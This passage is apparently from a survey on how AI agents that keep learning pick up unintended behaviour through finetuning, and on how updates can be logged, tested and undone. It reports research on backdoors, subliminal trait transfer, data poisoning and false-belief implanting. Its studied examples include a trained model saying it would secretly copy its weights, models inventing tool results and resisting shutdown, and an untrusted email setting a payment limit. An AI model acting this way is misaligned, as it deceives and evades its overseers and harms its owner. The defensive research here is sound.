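The spread also depends on which model does the learning. Domingues and colleagues trained eight open models on each of 13 narrow datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour on subjects outside the training data. If r is the share of answers that show a behaviour, their score is:

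score = (r after training − r before) / (1 − r before)

A rise from 20% to 60% therefore scores 0.5, because the behaviour has covered half of the distance to its maximum. Averaged over all the datasets and behaviours, the models scored:

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 |
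| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 |

The lists of training items in the eight logs would be identical. Some of the differences may have more mundane causes, however. Ministral lost nearly seven percentage points on tests of general ability, which may have inflated its score, and the adapters may have had little effect on Qwen3.8-27B because of its unusual architecture. Each model also had only one training run per dataset. As a check, Domingues and colleagues trained the models on the same questions with good answers, and these models hardly changed.

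Training can also change unexpected kinds of behaviour. Averaged over the eight models, training on faulty mathematics produced no misaligned answers on the eight questions researchers usually ask, but raised the deception score by 0.31. An operator who ran only those questions would have passed the models.

Researchers disagree about why this happens. In one group of explanations, the model learns what sort of character would write such text. A pretrained model can imitate many characters, and examples of careless or malicious work strengthen the characters that would produce such work. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) supports this with models that learned a character, such as a flatterer, from examples on one subject and then showed it in advice on others, including health, careers and car maintenance. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) adds that how far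 the behavior spreads depends on how the character called up by the training context compares with the model's default one.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, think this explanation treats the model too much like a person. They used the model's internal states from before training to measure how far each of 822 test questions was from the average training example. After training, closer questions tended to get more harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness over 12 combinations of model and dataset. Models that were only prompted to act evil showed no such pattern on average. If training had replaced the usual assistant with a generally evil character, distance shouldn't have mattered so much.

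Format also mattered. When Li and colleagues put the same content into code instead of questions and advice, it caused 52.5% less misalignment on average. Two items can therefore mean the same thing to a human reader but have quite different effects on the model. An operator who logs only a summary of each item would lose the information about its format.

Adding a few random tokens to a question could greatly change how harmful the answer was, and distance did not predict those changes. But other groups have also found regularities. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, used a model's internal states before training to predict how well aligned its answers would be afterward. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) relates the spread of a trait to how strongly the model shows it on the training subject. An operator might eventually use such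 measurements to spot problems before an update, but they come from running the model, not from reading the log.

### Harmless items that add up to something harmful

With insecure code, a reader can at least reject each bad item. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley and colleagues later trained models on outdated bird names, each of which a reader would accept. According to Nief and colleagues, the models sometimes took on the persona of someone from the period when those names were current.

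In a more worrying experiment, the training items were ordinary biographical details, such as a taste in music. No single detail identified anybody, but together they matched a notorious dictator, and the model adopted his persona and became broadly misaligned. Domingues and colleagues list other innocuous datasets that have caused emergent misalignment, including a dataset of unusual aesthetic preferences.

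The same 2025 paper introduced inductive backdoors. A backdoor is a behaviour that a model shows only when its prompt contains a certain trigger. Usually the training data includes examples that pair the trigger with the behaviour, so an auditor who finds those examples has found the backdoor. With an inductive backdoor, the model infers both the trigger and the behaviour from related material. Betley and colleagues trained a model on the benevolent goals of a film character who had been a villain in an earlier film. When a prompt gave the year in which the earlier film is set, the model switched to the villain's goals, even though no item in its training data mentioned them.

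Backdoors can also pass from one model to another through unrelated text. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name, then trained a student on the teacher's lists of numbers, which contained no names or French. The student answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with a woman's name and for none with a man's. Dang and colleagues failed to transfer a similar backdoor between agents, but their teacher had learned it less reliably.

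The accounts assistant could learn something harmful from accurate notes. Suppose that over three months it writes 200 notes, each correctly recording that a manager approved a payment within a few seconds. Nothing in any note suggests skipping the approval, but the assistant might learn from all of them together that approval is a formality.

Checking every combination of items isn't practical, because a log of 1,000 items contains 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three. Attribution scores don't solve this, since they can misjudge items that have an effect only in combination. An auditor could instead ask what the whole collection has in common, or give the log to another model and ask who would have written it. That might have exposed the dictator, because his biography is well known. It would be less likely to expose a pattern that nobody has thought of.

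Removing items can create a pattern. The filter in Dang and colleagues' experiment discarded between 39% and 84% of the destructive teacher's plans, and for some tasks it left none. The student may have learned partly from which tasks remained. If so, an auditor could approve every surviving plan and still miss the signal. The evidence for this is weak, and the habit also transferred in larger models for which the filter kept most of the data. A log should still list the rejected items, so that an auditor can see how the filter changed the collection.

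### Learning a claim and losing the warning

A reader can also misjudge an item whose meaning is clear. In 2026, researchers trained models on documents containing invented claims, such as the claim that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. They surrounded each document with warnings that the story was false. They then asked 50 questions about each claim and counted the answers that treated it as true. The main tests used six claims and Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a large open model.

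| What the model received | Answers that treated the claim as true |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.5% |
| Training on documents that presented the claim as true | 92.4% |
| Training on the same documents with warnings | 88.6% |
| The documents and warnings in its prompt, without training | 15.3% |

The researchers call this Negation Neglect. It persisted when they put a warning before and after every sentence that mentioned the claim. A smaller model also learned claims as true when the documents labelled them as fiction or gave them a 3% probability.

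The rate fell to 39.9% when the warnings also gave the true version of events, such as the name of the real winner. It fell to 0% for one claim and 7% for another when the documents negated the claim within the sentence itself ("Ed Sheeran did not win").

An earlier paper, *Believe It or Not* (2025), found a milder form of the effect. Clear signs that a document was false weakened the resulting belief only when the claim was outrageous. The models easily recognised the disclaimers when asked about them directly, so either they did not use this ability during training or they learned the claim despite recognising that the document was false. Adding an instruction to pretend that the claim was true did prevent the models from learning it as true.

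Critics point out that models treat Harry Potter as fiction, so they must be able to learn from text without treating all of it as true. The researchers reply that many other documents describe the books as fiction, whereas their own training documents for each claim all told the false story. When they mixed documents that asserted a claim with an equal number that denied it directly, the trained models treated the least plausible claims as false. They also suspect that text with this kind of warning attached is rare in models' earlier training data. The results didn't change with the rank of the LoRA adapter up to 64, the highest they tried. They did not test training on all the weights, so their results don't show whether this problem, too, is worse for adapters.

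For the accounts assistant, a label can therefore work in text memory but fail in training. Suppose its log contains the outside email, marked "Untrusted: the sender has no authority to set this limit". If the assistant reads the email and the label together, it will probably ignore the $900 figure. In Zhan and colleagues' tests, separate authority labels prevented most unauthorised actions. But if a program trains an adapter on the labelled email, the adapter may learn the $900 limit without the label. An auditor who later reads the log entry, which is still accurate, would then wrongly conclude that the adapter had learned both.

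The operator could avoid this by leaving untrusted items out of training and stating the correct rule plainly, as in "The limit is $500." Question-and-answer pairs may be safer than annotated documents because a pair can state the right answer directly.

Warnings about behaviour can fail in the same way. The researchers trained models on conversations in which an assistant behaved badly, each preceded by a statement that the model should not respond like this. Some models still adopted the behaviour. An agent that trains on its own mistakes could therefore learn to repeat them, even if they are clearly labelled as mistakes.

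### One belief in different settings

Even when a model learns exactly what the items say, the log doesn't show where the model will apply it. Another experiment from 2026 tested this with a belief about the moral status of AI. A researcher wrote a summary of an imaginary 2027 report, which concluded that 11 advanced AI systems with long-term memory were moral persons. The researcher used a model to turn the summary into 6,903 documents, including news articles and patent claims, then trained Qwen3-32B on them.

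The model learned the report well. It used the findings to answer indirect questions and make estimates, and often defended them when challenged. The researcher then asked 50 questions about an AI that had stolen money from its user because it felt it deserved payment. The original model almost never sided with the AI, while the trained model did so in 38% of its answers. A model that only had the summary in its prompt sided with the AI even more often.

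In longer conversations, the effect depended on the setting. When an automated interviewer asked about the welfare of AI systems, the trained model answered that it was a moral person and that it would be right to copy its weights to another server without telling its operator. But in five workplace scenarios, including one about deleting another AI's memory and one about paying another AI without permission, the trained model behaved much like the original. In a sixth, it invented the results of tool calls, which seemed to have little to do with the belief.

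The belief was narrower in some ways than a reader might expect. It had little effect on decisions at work, where it should have mattered, and it often needed a cue such as the year 2027 or the phrase "long-horizon". But it was also broader than expected, because the model applied the finding to itself even though the documents were about 11 other systems.

Each scenario had at most five runs per model, so small effects could have gone unnoticed. The automated judge also penalised the trained model for insisting the imaginary report was real, which exaggerated the change in the welfare interviews.

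A log of this training would list all 6,903 documents, and any reader could summarise the belief correctly. To predict the belief's consequences, the reader would also need to know which situations trigger it. The accounts assistant could learn the $500 limit and apply it to invoices, but fail to apply it when a request contains the word "refund", and extend it to the firm's travel bookings. The log entry for the limit would be the same in every case.

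### Exposure, timing and source

The log still establishes three facts about an item. If the record is complete and a replay confirms it, the owner knows that the program trained on the outside email. The owner also knows when this happened, which can rule out the email as the cause of a payment that the assistant made before the email arrived. Finally, the owner knows who sent the email and which model turned it into training text, and can find everything else from the same source.

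The owner doesn't learn what effect the email had or where that effect will appear. If no item in the log mentions deleting records, that is also only weak evidence that the adapter won't tend to delete them. The operator has to test the adapter to find out.

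## Testing each update beside the record

Some of this testing can happen before the update, while the operator can still leave an item out. The log holds every item as text, so a program can run each one through the current model and measure the model's response. After the update, the operator can compare the new model's answers with the old model's, or look for changes inside the model.

### Screening items before training

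When a model learns a fact to which it had assigned a very low probability, it may start repeating part of that fact in answers to unrelated questions. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues studied this in *How New Data Permeates LLM Knowledge and How to Dilute It* (2025), using Outlandish, a set of 1,320 short texts that each contain one of 12 keywords for colours, places, jobs or foods. One text about hurricanes ends by associating joy with the colour vermilion. After training on it, a model also described sand, polluted water and human skin as vermilion.

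To measure this spillover, they used prompts that shared the keyword's theme but had nothing to do with the text, such as "The color of the sand typically is". The score is an average over these prompts:

spillover = average of (probability of the keyword after training ÷ its probability before)

If training raises the probability of "vermilion" from 0.01% to 1% on one prompt, that prompt contributes 100 to the average.

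One study trained a model separately on each of 1,320 texts and measured how much each text's keyword spilled over into answers to other prompts. It compared these scores with eight measurements taken before training, including the text's length and readability. The best predictor of spillover was the probability the model had given the keyword in context. Keywords with a probability below about one in a thousand spilled over, while more probable ones spilled over very little. The pattern held in three families of models. Spillover was much weaker on prompts with a different theme, so a surprising colour mostly affected answers about colours.

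The operator of the accounts assistant could run the same check on the outside email. A program would give the model the email up to the dollar sign and look up the probability of "900". If that probability was one in 5,000, the operator could hold the email back or change how the model learns it. Sun and colleagues reduced spillover by 50% to 95% with two methods. One adds text that leads up to the surprising statement in smaller steps, and the other discards the largest weight changes. Keeping the email in text memory may also help. A post by one of the researchers, *What happens when LLMs learn new things?*, reports much less spillover when the model only reads the fact in its context.

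A check for surprising words works on single facts with an obvious keyword, but it would pass all 200 of the assistant's accurate notes about managers who approved payments within seconds, because none contains anything unlikely. Screening for changes in the assistant's character requires a test that measures it.

Researchers introduced persona vectors in 2025. Like the directions that Kowal and colleagues used for attribution, each vector represents a trait, such as flattery, in a model's internal state. According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), these vectors could predict and control the changes in character that narrow training produced. To screen a log, a program runs the items through the model and measures how far its internal state moves along each vector. The vectors seem fairly durable. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), vectors taken from an early stage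 of training still steered the finished model, so an operator may not need new ones after every small update.

Later results are less encouraging. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) used eight persona vectors to compare two ways of training a model on each of seven false facts. Only the vector for sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user, separated the two training sets for all seven facts, by 0.24 to 0.56 standard deviations. The researchers couldn't tell whether this difference was related to the misalignment they were studying. They also note that such a screen covers only traits someone chose in advance.

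The same items can also have different effects under different training methods. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt on a 32-billion-parameter model. Training on insecure code moved the model towards a misaligned persona when they used a low-rank adapter, but not when they trained all the weights. A screen that uses only the items and the original model would give the same prediction in both cases.

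### Forecasts by people and by language models

The operator could also ask a reader to predict the effect of the whole collection. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) introduces 6,575 small datasets that look mostly ordinary but change a model's behaviour in ways unrelated to their content. Twenty-one machine-learning researchers looked at some of these datasets and predicted which of eight behaviours each would cause. They were right 63% of the time, and a frontier language model was right 86% of the time.

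Those figures are inflated, because most datasets caused several of the eight behaviours and Ye and colleagues accepted any of them as correct. Random guessing would have scored 50%. The language model often answered that the trained model would resist being shut down, which was true of 67% of the datasets. When only the behaviour that a dataset was selected for counted as correct, the language model still did clearly better than the researchers, scoring 57% to their 21%, while guessing would have scored 12.5%.

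A harder test is to predict whether a particular failure will appear at all. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, collected over 5,000 questions of this kind, covering 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of failure. They scored forecasters by how often they gave a higher probability to a case in which the failure appeared than to one in which it didn't. Random guessing would score 0.5, and frontier models with a simple prompt scored between 0.48 and 0.65.

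Their own method scored 0.80 on models stronger than any it had learned from. It has a language model search the dataset and rate how strongly and how broadly the examples push towards misbehaviour. A simple statistical formula then combines those ratings with how common the failure usually is and how often the model already showed it.

Chen and colleagues also used the forecasts to remove suspicious examples from a public set of conversations. Models trained on the rest did better on multiple-choice tests of misalignment, but in longer, open-ended conversations their advantage over no filtering was too small to be sure of. The datasets had about 1,000 examples each, so the method might work differently on an agent's updates, which may contain only a few dozen items. A forecast can help the operator choose what to test, but it's too unreliable to replace the test.

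### Comparing answers before and after

Nagaraj, who proposed the hash chain for weight updates, also proposed a measure of how much each update changes a model's behaviour. When the model is first approved, its owner and an outside validator agree on a fixed set of questions and record the probability of every possible answer. After each update, a program asks the same questions again. The behavioural divergence of update t is:

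δₜ = sum over all questions and answers of: pₜ₋₁ × ln(pₜ₋₁ / pₜ)

Here pₜ₋₁ is the probability of an answer before the update, pₜ is its probability afterwards, and ln is the natural logarithm. This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if no probability has changed.

Suppose one of the questions presents the accounts assistant with an $850 invoice, and the only possible answers are to pay it or to ask for approval. Before an update, the assistant pays with a probability of 10% and asks with a probability of 90%. Afterwards, each has a probability of 50%. The divergence is:

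0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.5) + 0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.5) = −0.161 + 0.529 = 0.368

If the answers to all the other questions stay the same, 0.368 is also the total for the update.

Moving the weights the same distance can matter a great deal in one direction and very little in another, so measuring distance is not a reliable substitute for asking questions, though it is simpler. Nagaraj changed the weights of a small classifier by equal distances in two directions, and one change caused about 2.3 times as much divergence as the other. The gap can be much wider, because a model calculates the probabilities of possible answers using only the differences between their scores. A large weight change that adds 10 to the scores for both "pay" and "ask" therefore has no effect, while a much smaller one that raises only the score for "pay" makes payment more likely.

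Even training on harmless items changes some of a model's answers. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* reports that a model's animal preferences rose and fell during training on data that carried no preference, and that the preferences strongest at the start fluctuated most. The operator should therefore train a second adapter on neutral items for the same number of steps, and look for changes in the first adapter that go beyond those in the second.

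### Logging only when behaviour has moved

An agent that updates constantly would produce a very large number of test results. Nagaraj suggests adding up the divergences and writing an entry only when the sum since the last entry passes a threshold. In a simulation of 500 steps with a threshold of 0.005, a model that didn't learn produced no entries, a slow learner produced 29 and a fast learner 128.

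This rule suits the record of test results, but not the provenance log. An update that doesn't change the answers to the fixed questions may still have included the outside email, and the owner will need to know that if a problem turns up later. The rule also doesn't reduce the number of tests, because the program has to ask the questions after every update to calculate the sum.

The sum is also a poor guide to how far the model has moved from the version that the validator approved. In the $850 example, the same change can produce very different sums:

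| Probability of paying after each update | Sum of the divergences | Divergence between first and last |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, 50% | 0.368 | 0.368 |
| 10%, 20%, 30%, 40%, 50% | 0.104 | 0.368 |
| 10%, 50%, 10% | 0.879 | 0 |

In the last row, the assistant ends where it started but has the largest sum. The second row is more worrying because, with a threshold of 0.2, a change to 50% in four steps would not trigger an entry, while a single jump would. For small changes, the divergence grows with the square of the change, so splitting a change into twice as many steps roughly halves the sum. Nagaraj therefore treats the sum as a measure of activity, not distance. To measure distance, the operator can also compare each new version directly with the approved one, whose answers are already on file.

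### Using real requests as the test

A fixed set of questions tests only what someone thought to ask. In *Where Did the Update Go?*, Usama and Qadir (2026) test updates on the requests a model receives in ordinary use. Before training, the developer declares which requests the update should affect and publishes a hash of the declaration, so that nobody can change the declaration later. The old and new models then answer the same requests. Any changed decision on a request outside the declaration counts as leakage, even if the new decision is better. Nobody has to know the right answers, because the test only compares the two models' decisions.

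For example, the operator of the accounts assistant might declare that an update should affect only courier invoices. Any resulting change in how the assistant treats travel bookings would then be leakage.

Usama and Qadir used LoRA to teach models a new subject or policy and found a lot of leakage, with only 7% to 36% of the changed decisions falling inside the declared area. Ordinary accuracy scores did not reveal the problem. After medical and legal updates to their two main models, accuracy outside the declared area moved by at most 1.3 percentage points, yet 7% to 13% of the decisions there had switched from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Across 256 trained models, leakage had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the KL divergence on requests outside the declared area. This supports Nagaraj's choice of measure, as long as the test questions resemble the requests the agent gets.

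Adding ordinary requests to the training and penalising the new model for departing from the old model's decisions on them reduced leakage. With this change, a few hundred to a few thousand requests were enough to certify that leakage was below 5%. The change also made one of the two models lose part of a small improvement in medicine.

The method works for multiple-choice decisions and similar outputs, which would include paying an invoice or asking for approval. It doesn't work for open conversation, where no update could pass because processing the same requests in different batches changed the substance of 11% to 21% of even an unchanged model's replies.

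If an update does teach a bad habit, a few tests may be enough to estimate how far it has spread. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* compared how often models gave unsafe or sycophantic answers on the subject of their training and on other subjects. If Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, the two rates followed a straight line:

Φ⁻¹(rate on another subject) ≈ α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate on the training subject)

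The numbers α and β depend on the pair of subjects but were similar for most of the five models tested. When fitted to four models and used to predict the fifth, the line explained a median of 94% of the variation for sycophancy and 67% for unsafe answers. Sycophancy spread almost completely from one subject to another, so a model that flattered users in 40% of legal answers would do so in roughly 40% of financial ones.

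For unsafe answers, changing LoRA's rank hardly affected the slope. Training only the last three layers lowered the slope for all ten pairs of subjects, so the model could learn its training material with less effect elsewhere.

### Reading the update itself

Tests of answers can reveal a habit only if somebody asks the right question. Another approach is to look for what the update changed inside the model. Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that this can reveal the subject of the training without any access to the training data. Their method has four steps:

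1. Run the original and the trained model on 10,000 random texts that have nothing to do with the training.
2. At each of the first five tokens, subtract the original model's internal state from the trained model's, and average the differences over all the texts.
3. Use the model's own vocabulary to find the words that best match each average difference.
4. Add a multiple of the difference to the trained model's internal state while it writes, which exaggerates whatever the training taught it.

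Researchers tried this on 33 trained models. One had developed a preference for cats after training on lists of numbers, and the words that matched the difference training made included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". The log of that training would have shown a reader only numbers. An AI auditor given these results identified the general purpose of the training more than twice as well as one that could only chat with the models, and did over 30 times better on specific details.

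The traces are strong partly because every training example in these models had something in common. When Minder and colleagues mixed unrelated text into the training data, most of the trace disappeared. A week of the accounts assistant's work would cover invoices, travel, suppliers and other topics, so its adapter might be harder to interpret than the models in the experiment. An update from a single session would be more like those models.

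Language models can now read some weights directly. In *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, Nusrat and Nusrat (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 the raw weights of small networks that decide whether a radiotherapy request goes to automated planning or to a physicist. It named the broken rule in 16 of 18 networks with a planted flaw, but cleared only two of five healthy networks and found only one of three hidden triggers. Running the networks on test cases and comparing their decisions with the written rules caught every flaw.

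The largest of these networks had 4,801 parameters, while an adapter can easily have a thousand times as many. Nusrat and Nusrat also cite a test in which GPT-6 Astra compared the weights of two copies of a 270-million-parameter language model and couldn't tell which one had learned to agree with its user.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests a narrower internal check. If researchers knew which parts of a model make it refuse harmful requests, a program could verify after every update that those parts still work, and might detect damage before the model's answers changed. The Initiative says mature methods for tracking such parts through training don't exist yet.

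### Limits of testing

A test covers only the inputs it includes. The students in Vo and colleagues' experiment stopped mentioning owls when the test left out their usual system prompt, although they still had the trait. The accounts assistant might answer every question in the fixed set safely and still pay an invoice without asking when a new supplier requests payment in a foreign currency.

Asking more questions would help, but Nagaraj proves that no output test of this kind can detect every weight change. Nagaraj assumes that a test can only detect divergence above some nonzero threshold, because smaller divergences can't be told apart from noise, such as the rounding differences between two runs of the same model. A model's answer probabilities change smoothly with its weights, and the divergence is zero when the weights stay the same. So whatever the threshold, any sufficiently small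 weight change, in any direction, stays below it.

With a threshold of 0.001, for instance, the probability of paying the $850 invoice could rise from 10% to 11.3% without detection. A better test lowers the threshold but can't bring it to zero. The proof doesn't show how large the undetectable weight changes can be in a real language model, or that any of them would be harmful. But a change that has a tiny effect on the tested questions could have a larger effect on others.

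Test results also go out of date as the agent learns. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) points out that copies of the same system develop differently after release because they meet different users and tasks. A test of the released version then describes none of them exactly. Testing each copy after every update would be ideal, but the paper considers this infeasible for systems that learn often and separately for each user. If 10,000 users each had an assistant that trained every night, a test of 500 questions would require 5 million answers a night. A firm with one assistant that trains once a week could still test every update.

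For larger systems, they propose simulating months of use before release and pausing learning at intervals to run tests. The pauses matter because a model that learns during testing may learn to pass the tests, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative warns. The results could then be used to train a monitor to forecast how a deployed copy will change.

Pacchiardi and colleagues see two possible obstacles. Learning may be chaotic, so that two nearly identical assistants end up behaving very differently after one reads an extra email. A system may also have several stable patterns of behaviour, and the simulations may reach only the harmless ones. One pair of diverging runs would show the first problem, but no number of well-behaved runs can rule out either. No one yet knows how often these problems occur in real agents.

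Some evidence indicates that repeated training amplifies traits less than this suggests. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026), researchers trained models over several cycles on text from the previous cycle's model. With ordinary training on examples, traits mostly persisted or faded. They sometimes grew when the training rewarded preferred answers over rejected ones and each cycle continued from the previous cycle's model. Starting every cycle from the original model removed that growth. An operator with a complete log could do the same by training each new adapter on the frozen base model instead of adding to the previous adapter.

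## Correcting and deleting what was learned

Suppose a test shows that the accounts assistant now pays $850 invoices without asking, and retraining traces the change to the outside email. A plain correction in the assistant's notes might be enough to restore the $500 limit the owner wants. But the email's sender might also ask the firm to erase their personal data. The firm would then have to find every copy of the email and everything the assistant derived from it, which it can't do without a record.

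### OpenClaw's purge command

OpenClaw's provenance plan, which contains the union rule for origins, also describes a command called "memory forget". OpenClaw designed it mainly for employees who leave a firm and for erasure requests under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. It works as follows:

1. The operator selects sessions by identifier, by participant or by source, such as everything that arrived through Gmail. A dry run lists what the command would delete.
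2. The code finds every memory entry whose origin set includes a selected session and removes the whole entry. It also removes any line in the memory files that quotes those sessions word for word.
3. It deletes the matching text and embeddings from the search index, then clears short-term memory and the backups that consolidation keeps.
4. It stores a tombstone for each session, so that later consolidation and indexing skip it. Otherwise the next round could read the old transcript and recreate the same memories.
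5. It lists any files that the agent edited directly during those sessions, so that a person can check them.

If the owner purges session 2, which contained the email, the invoice rule and the payment guide are also deleted because session 2 is in their origin sets. The owner's message about the $500 limit and the reminder about due dates came from other sessions, so the owner can run consolidation again to build a new rule from them. Having a model rewrite the guide without the email's contribution would preserve more, but the plan rules this out because the owner would have to trust the model to find every trace of the email.

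The command has shipped, and the release notes for OpenClaw's *v2026.8.1* (2026) describe it. The manual page, OpenClaw's *Memory provenance and deletion*, lists what may remain after a purge:

- the original transcripts and their archives
- memories from before OpenClaw tracked origins, and untracked paraphrases
- most of what the agent wrote directly into its memory files
- other agents' memories, exports and external backups

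The tombstone covers only one session, so the assistant can relearn the $900 figure if the sender writes again tomorrow. A separate setting keeps future email sessions out of consolidation, but the agent can still write to its memory files during those sessions. According to OpenClaw, tombstones also are not physical or cryptographic erasure and don't prove legal compliance.

The purge deletes text and embeddings but not adapters. It also deletes the origin rows for session 2, so the owner should use those rows before the purge to find any training run that included the invoice rule.

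### Whether deletion reaches derived copies

In *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues planted random codes in chat histories, let a system summarise the histories, then deleted the codes in several ways. Across 50 histories, deleting only the original message left the code recoverable from a summary about 20% of the time, the same rate as deleting nothing. Rewriting the summary from cleaned text, deleting the summary, or blanking out the code each reduced the rate to zero. They checked only for exact strings, so their test would miss information that a summary had paraphrased, such as someone's medical condition.

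An attacker who steals the storage can recover more. In *Forget the Lineage*, Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026) planted 71 secrets, such as a new door code, in ten long conversations and had a 7-billion-parameter model write the memories. After ordinary deletion, an attacker with every file could recover 70 of them, partly because the database kept deleted rows in its free space. Encrypting each item separately and destroying the key for the message being forgotten still left 67 recoverable, because the model had copied them into summaries and facts. They also found that one version of Mem0 copies deleted text into a history table.

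Commercial agents can also reveal information after it has been deleted. *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) tested five AI agents in June and July 2026 by giving them the personal details of invented users, deleting all the memories and chat histories, and then asking about those details. All five still revealed some, with average rates from 2.1% for Claude to 17.8% for ChatGPT. The test used only two invented users, so the ranking may not be reliable, and it couldn't show where the details had survived.

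*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that an agent can complete its task while a deleted fact still shapes the answer. Ordinary performance tests won't catch this, so an operator has to test deletion separately by searching for the fact in every summary, cache and index.

Some systems try to delete less. *Stashbird* (2026) records which conversations support each stored relation and keeps the relation as long as one of them remains. It withdraws affected summaries from search until a model has rewritten them. If three employees had each told the accounts assistant to pay courier invoices, deleting one conversation would leave the rule in place because the other two still support it. This approach suits facts that several people stated independently, but it depends on the system having correctly recorded which conversations support each relation.

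### Removing an item from weights

An adapter has no entry for the email that an operator could delete, and the email also affected every later training step. The operator has five main options:

| Option | What it guarantees | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain without the item and everything derived from it | The item had no part in the new weights | All the training since the starting point |
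| Retrain only the affected part | The same, if each part trained separately | The training of one part |
| Remove a separate adapter | The model has nothing from that adapter | Everything else the adapter learned |
| Return to an earlier version | The exact earlier weights | Everything learned since |
| Approximate unlearning | No exact result, only scores on tests | Some training, and possible damage to other abilities |

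Bourtoule and colleagues introduced the idea of retraining only the affected part in 2021, with a method called SISA. It divides the training data into separate groups, trains a model on each and combines their answers. To forget an item, the developer retrains only the model for that item's group. With ten equal groups, this takes about a tenth of the compute needed to retrain them all. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Unlearning*, describe this as the first approach to unlearning researchers explored. An agent's operator could do something similar by training one adapter per client, but the agent might not learn rules that depend on two clients together.

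Removing an adapter is exact only if the adapter has stayed separate. If the operator has merged it into the model, they have to restore the original weights from a saved copy. If a second adapter was trained while the first was switched on, the second may have learned from the first one's behaviour.

*In-Cell Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to remove learned changes exactly from models that store weights in 4 bits. Such a model stores each weight as one of 16 codes, and a range of values rounds to each code. If neighbouring codes stand for 0.10 and 0.20, for example, a weight at 0.10 can rise to 0.14 and still round to 0.10. The method keeps each weight within the range that rounds to its original code during training, and stores the changes in a separate file. Subtracting those changes restores the released model.

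After each of six updates to an 8-billion-parameter model, all 6.9 billion weights covered by the method still rounded back to the released codes. In two runs on a smaller model, one weight in 1.4 billion left the range that rounds to its released code at the sixth update. Each update also leaves less room for later ones. To restore that room, the operator rounds the weights again, which produces a new release. Doing so changed between 1.1% and 34.6% of the codes. Subtracting a later update then recovers only the new release, so an operator who wants to go back further must keep the old file.

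Stored internal states can also allow exact deletion. In an ordinary language model, hiding a passage's states isn't enough, because the states for later text already reflect it. *Memory as a cache* (2026) uses a design in which deleting a block leaves the memory identical to one that never encoded it. In a test of copying rare words, deleting the relevant blocks cut accuracy from about 60% to 36%. The remaining accuracy came from the model's weights and nearby text.

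### Approximate unlearning

Approximate unlearning trains the model further so that it behaves as if it had never seen an item. Wang and colleagues argue that the operator must remove the item from an agent's weights and text memory at the same time, because each can restore what was removed from the other, an effect they call backflow. If the operator cleans only the weights, the assistant can read the $900 limit in an old summary and train on it again. The adapter may also lead the assistant to write the limit into a new note if the operator has cleaned only the text.

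Their method blocks and deletes the text memories first, along with entries that depend only on them. It then trains the model to imitate the nearly random answers of an untrained model on the items to forget, while training it normally on everything else. They tested this with 100 medical exam questions. The last column of the table shows how well an attacker can tell from its loss whether the model was trained on a question, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

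| What the researchers cleaned | Correct answers to the forgotten questions | Attacker's score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 89.3% | 0.637 |
| Text memory only | 85.7% | 0.621 |
| Weights only | 74.3% | 0.583 |
| Both | 73.0% | 0.552 |

Cleaning both worked best on each measure, though cleaning the weights caused most of the fall in correct answers. A medical model can answer many exam questions from general knowledge, so the 73% is hard to interpret without the score of a model that never trained on those questions.

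Han found that attempts to train outdated memories out of an agent that learns through adapters were unstable. O'Neill and colleagues' results also call for caution, because their models still assigned facts a higher probability than before training, even when they could no longer state them. An operator who has promised to erase the email should therefore retrain or roll back if possible, and use approximate unlearning only when the log or the earlier weights are missing.

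### Rolling back and replaying the clean items

After returning to an earlier adapter, an operator with a provenance log can train on the legitimate later items again. Suppose the assistant's adapter has had four updates:

| Update | Items in the log | What the operator does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The owner's message: pay up to $500 without asking | Returns to the adapter saved after this update |
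| 2 | Question-and-answer pairs from the outside email | Leaves them out |
| 3 | The owner's reminder to pay suppliers within 30 days | Trains on it again |
| 4 | The assistant's note that paying an $850 invoice went well | Leaves it out |

The note in the fourth update exists only because of the email, so training on the note again could bring the habit back. To find the note, the operator needs a log that links it to the payment and links the payment to the adapter that made it.

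The reminder in the third update came from the owner, but the program may have trained on question-and-answer pairs that the assistant wrote about the reminder after learning from the email. A model's text can carry its habits even when the subject is unrelated, so the operator should discard those pairs and generate new ones with the adapter from the first update.

"As if it had never seen the email" can therefore mean two things. If the operator retrains on the old pairs, the result shows what the assistant would have learned from the same later text without the email. If the operator has the pairs rewritten, the result is closer to what would have happened had the email never arrived. Neither method can reconstruct the messages the owner would have sent if the assistant had behaved differently.

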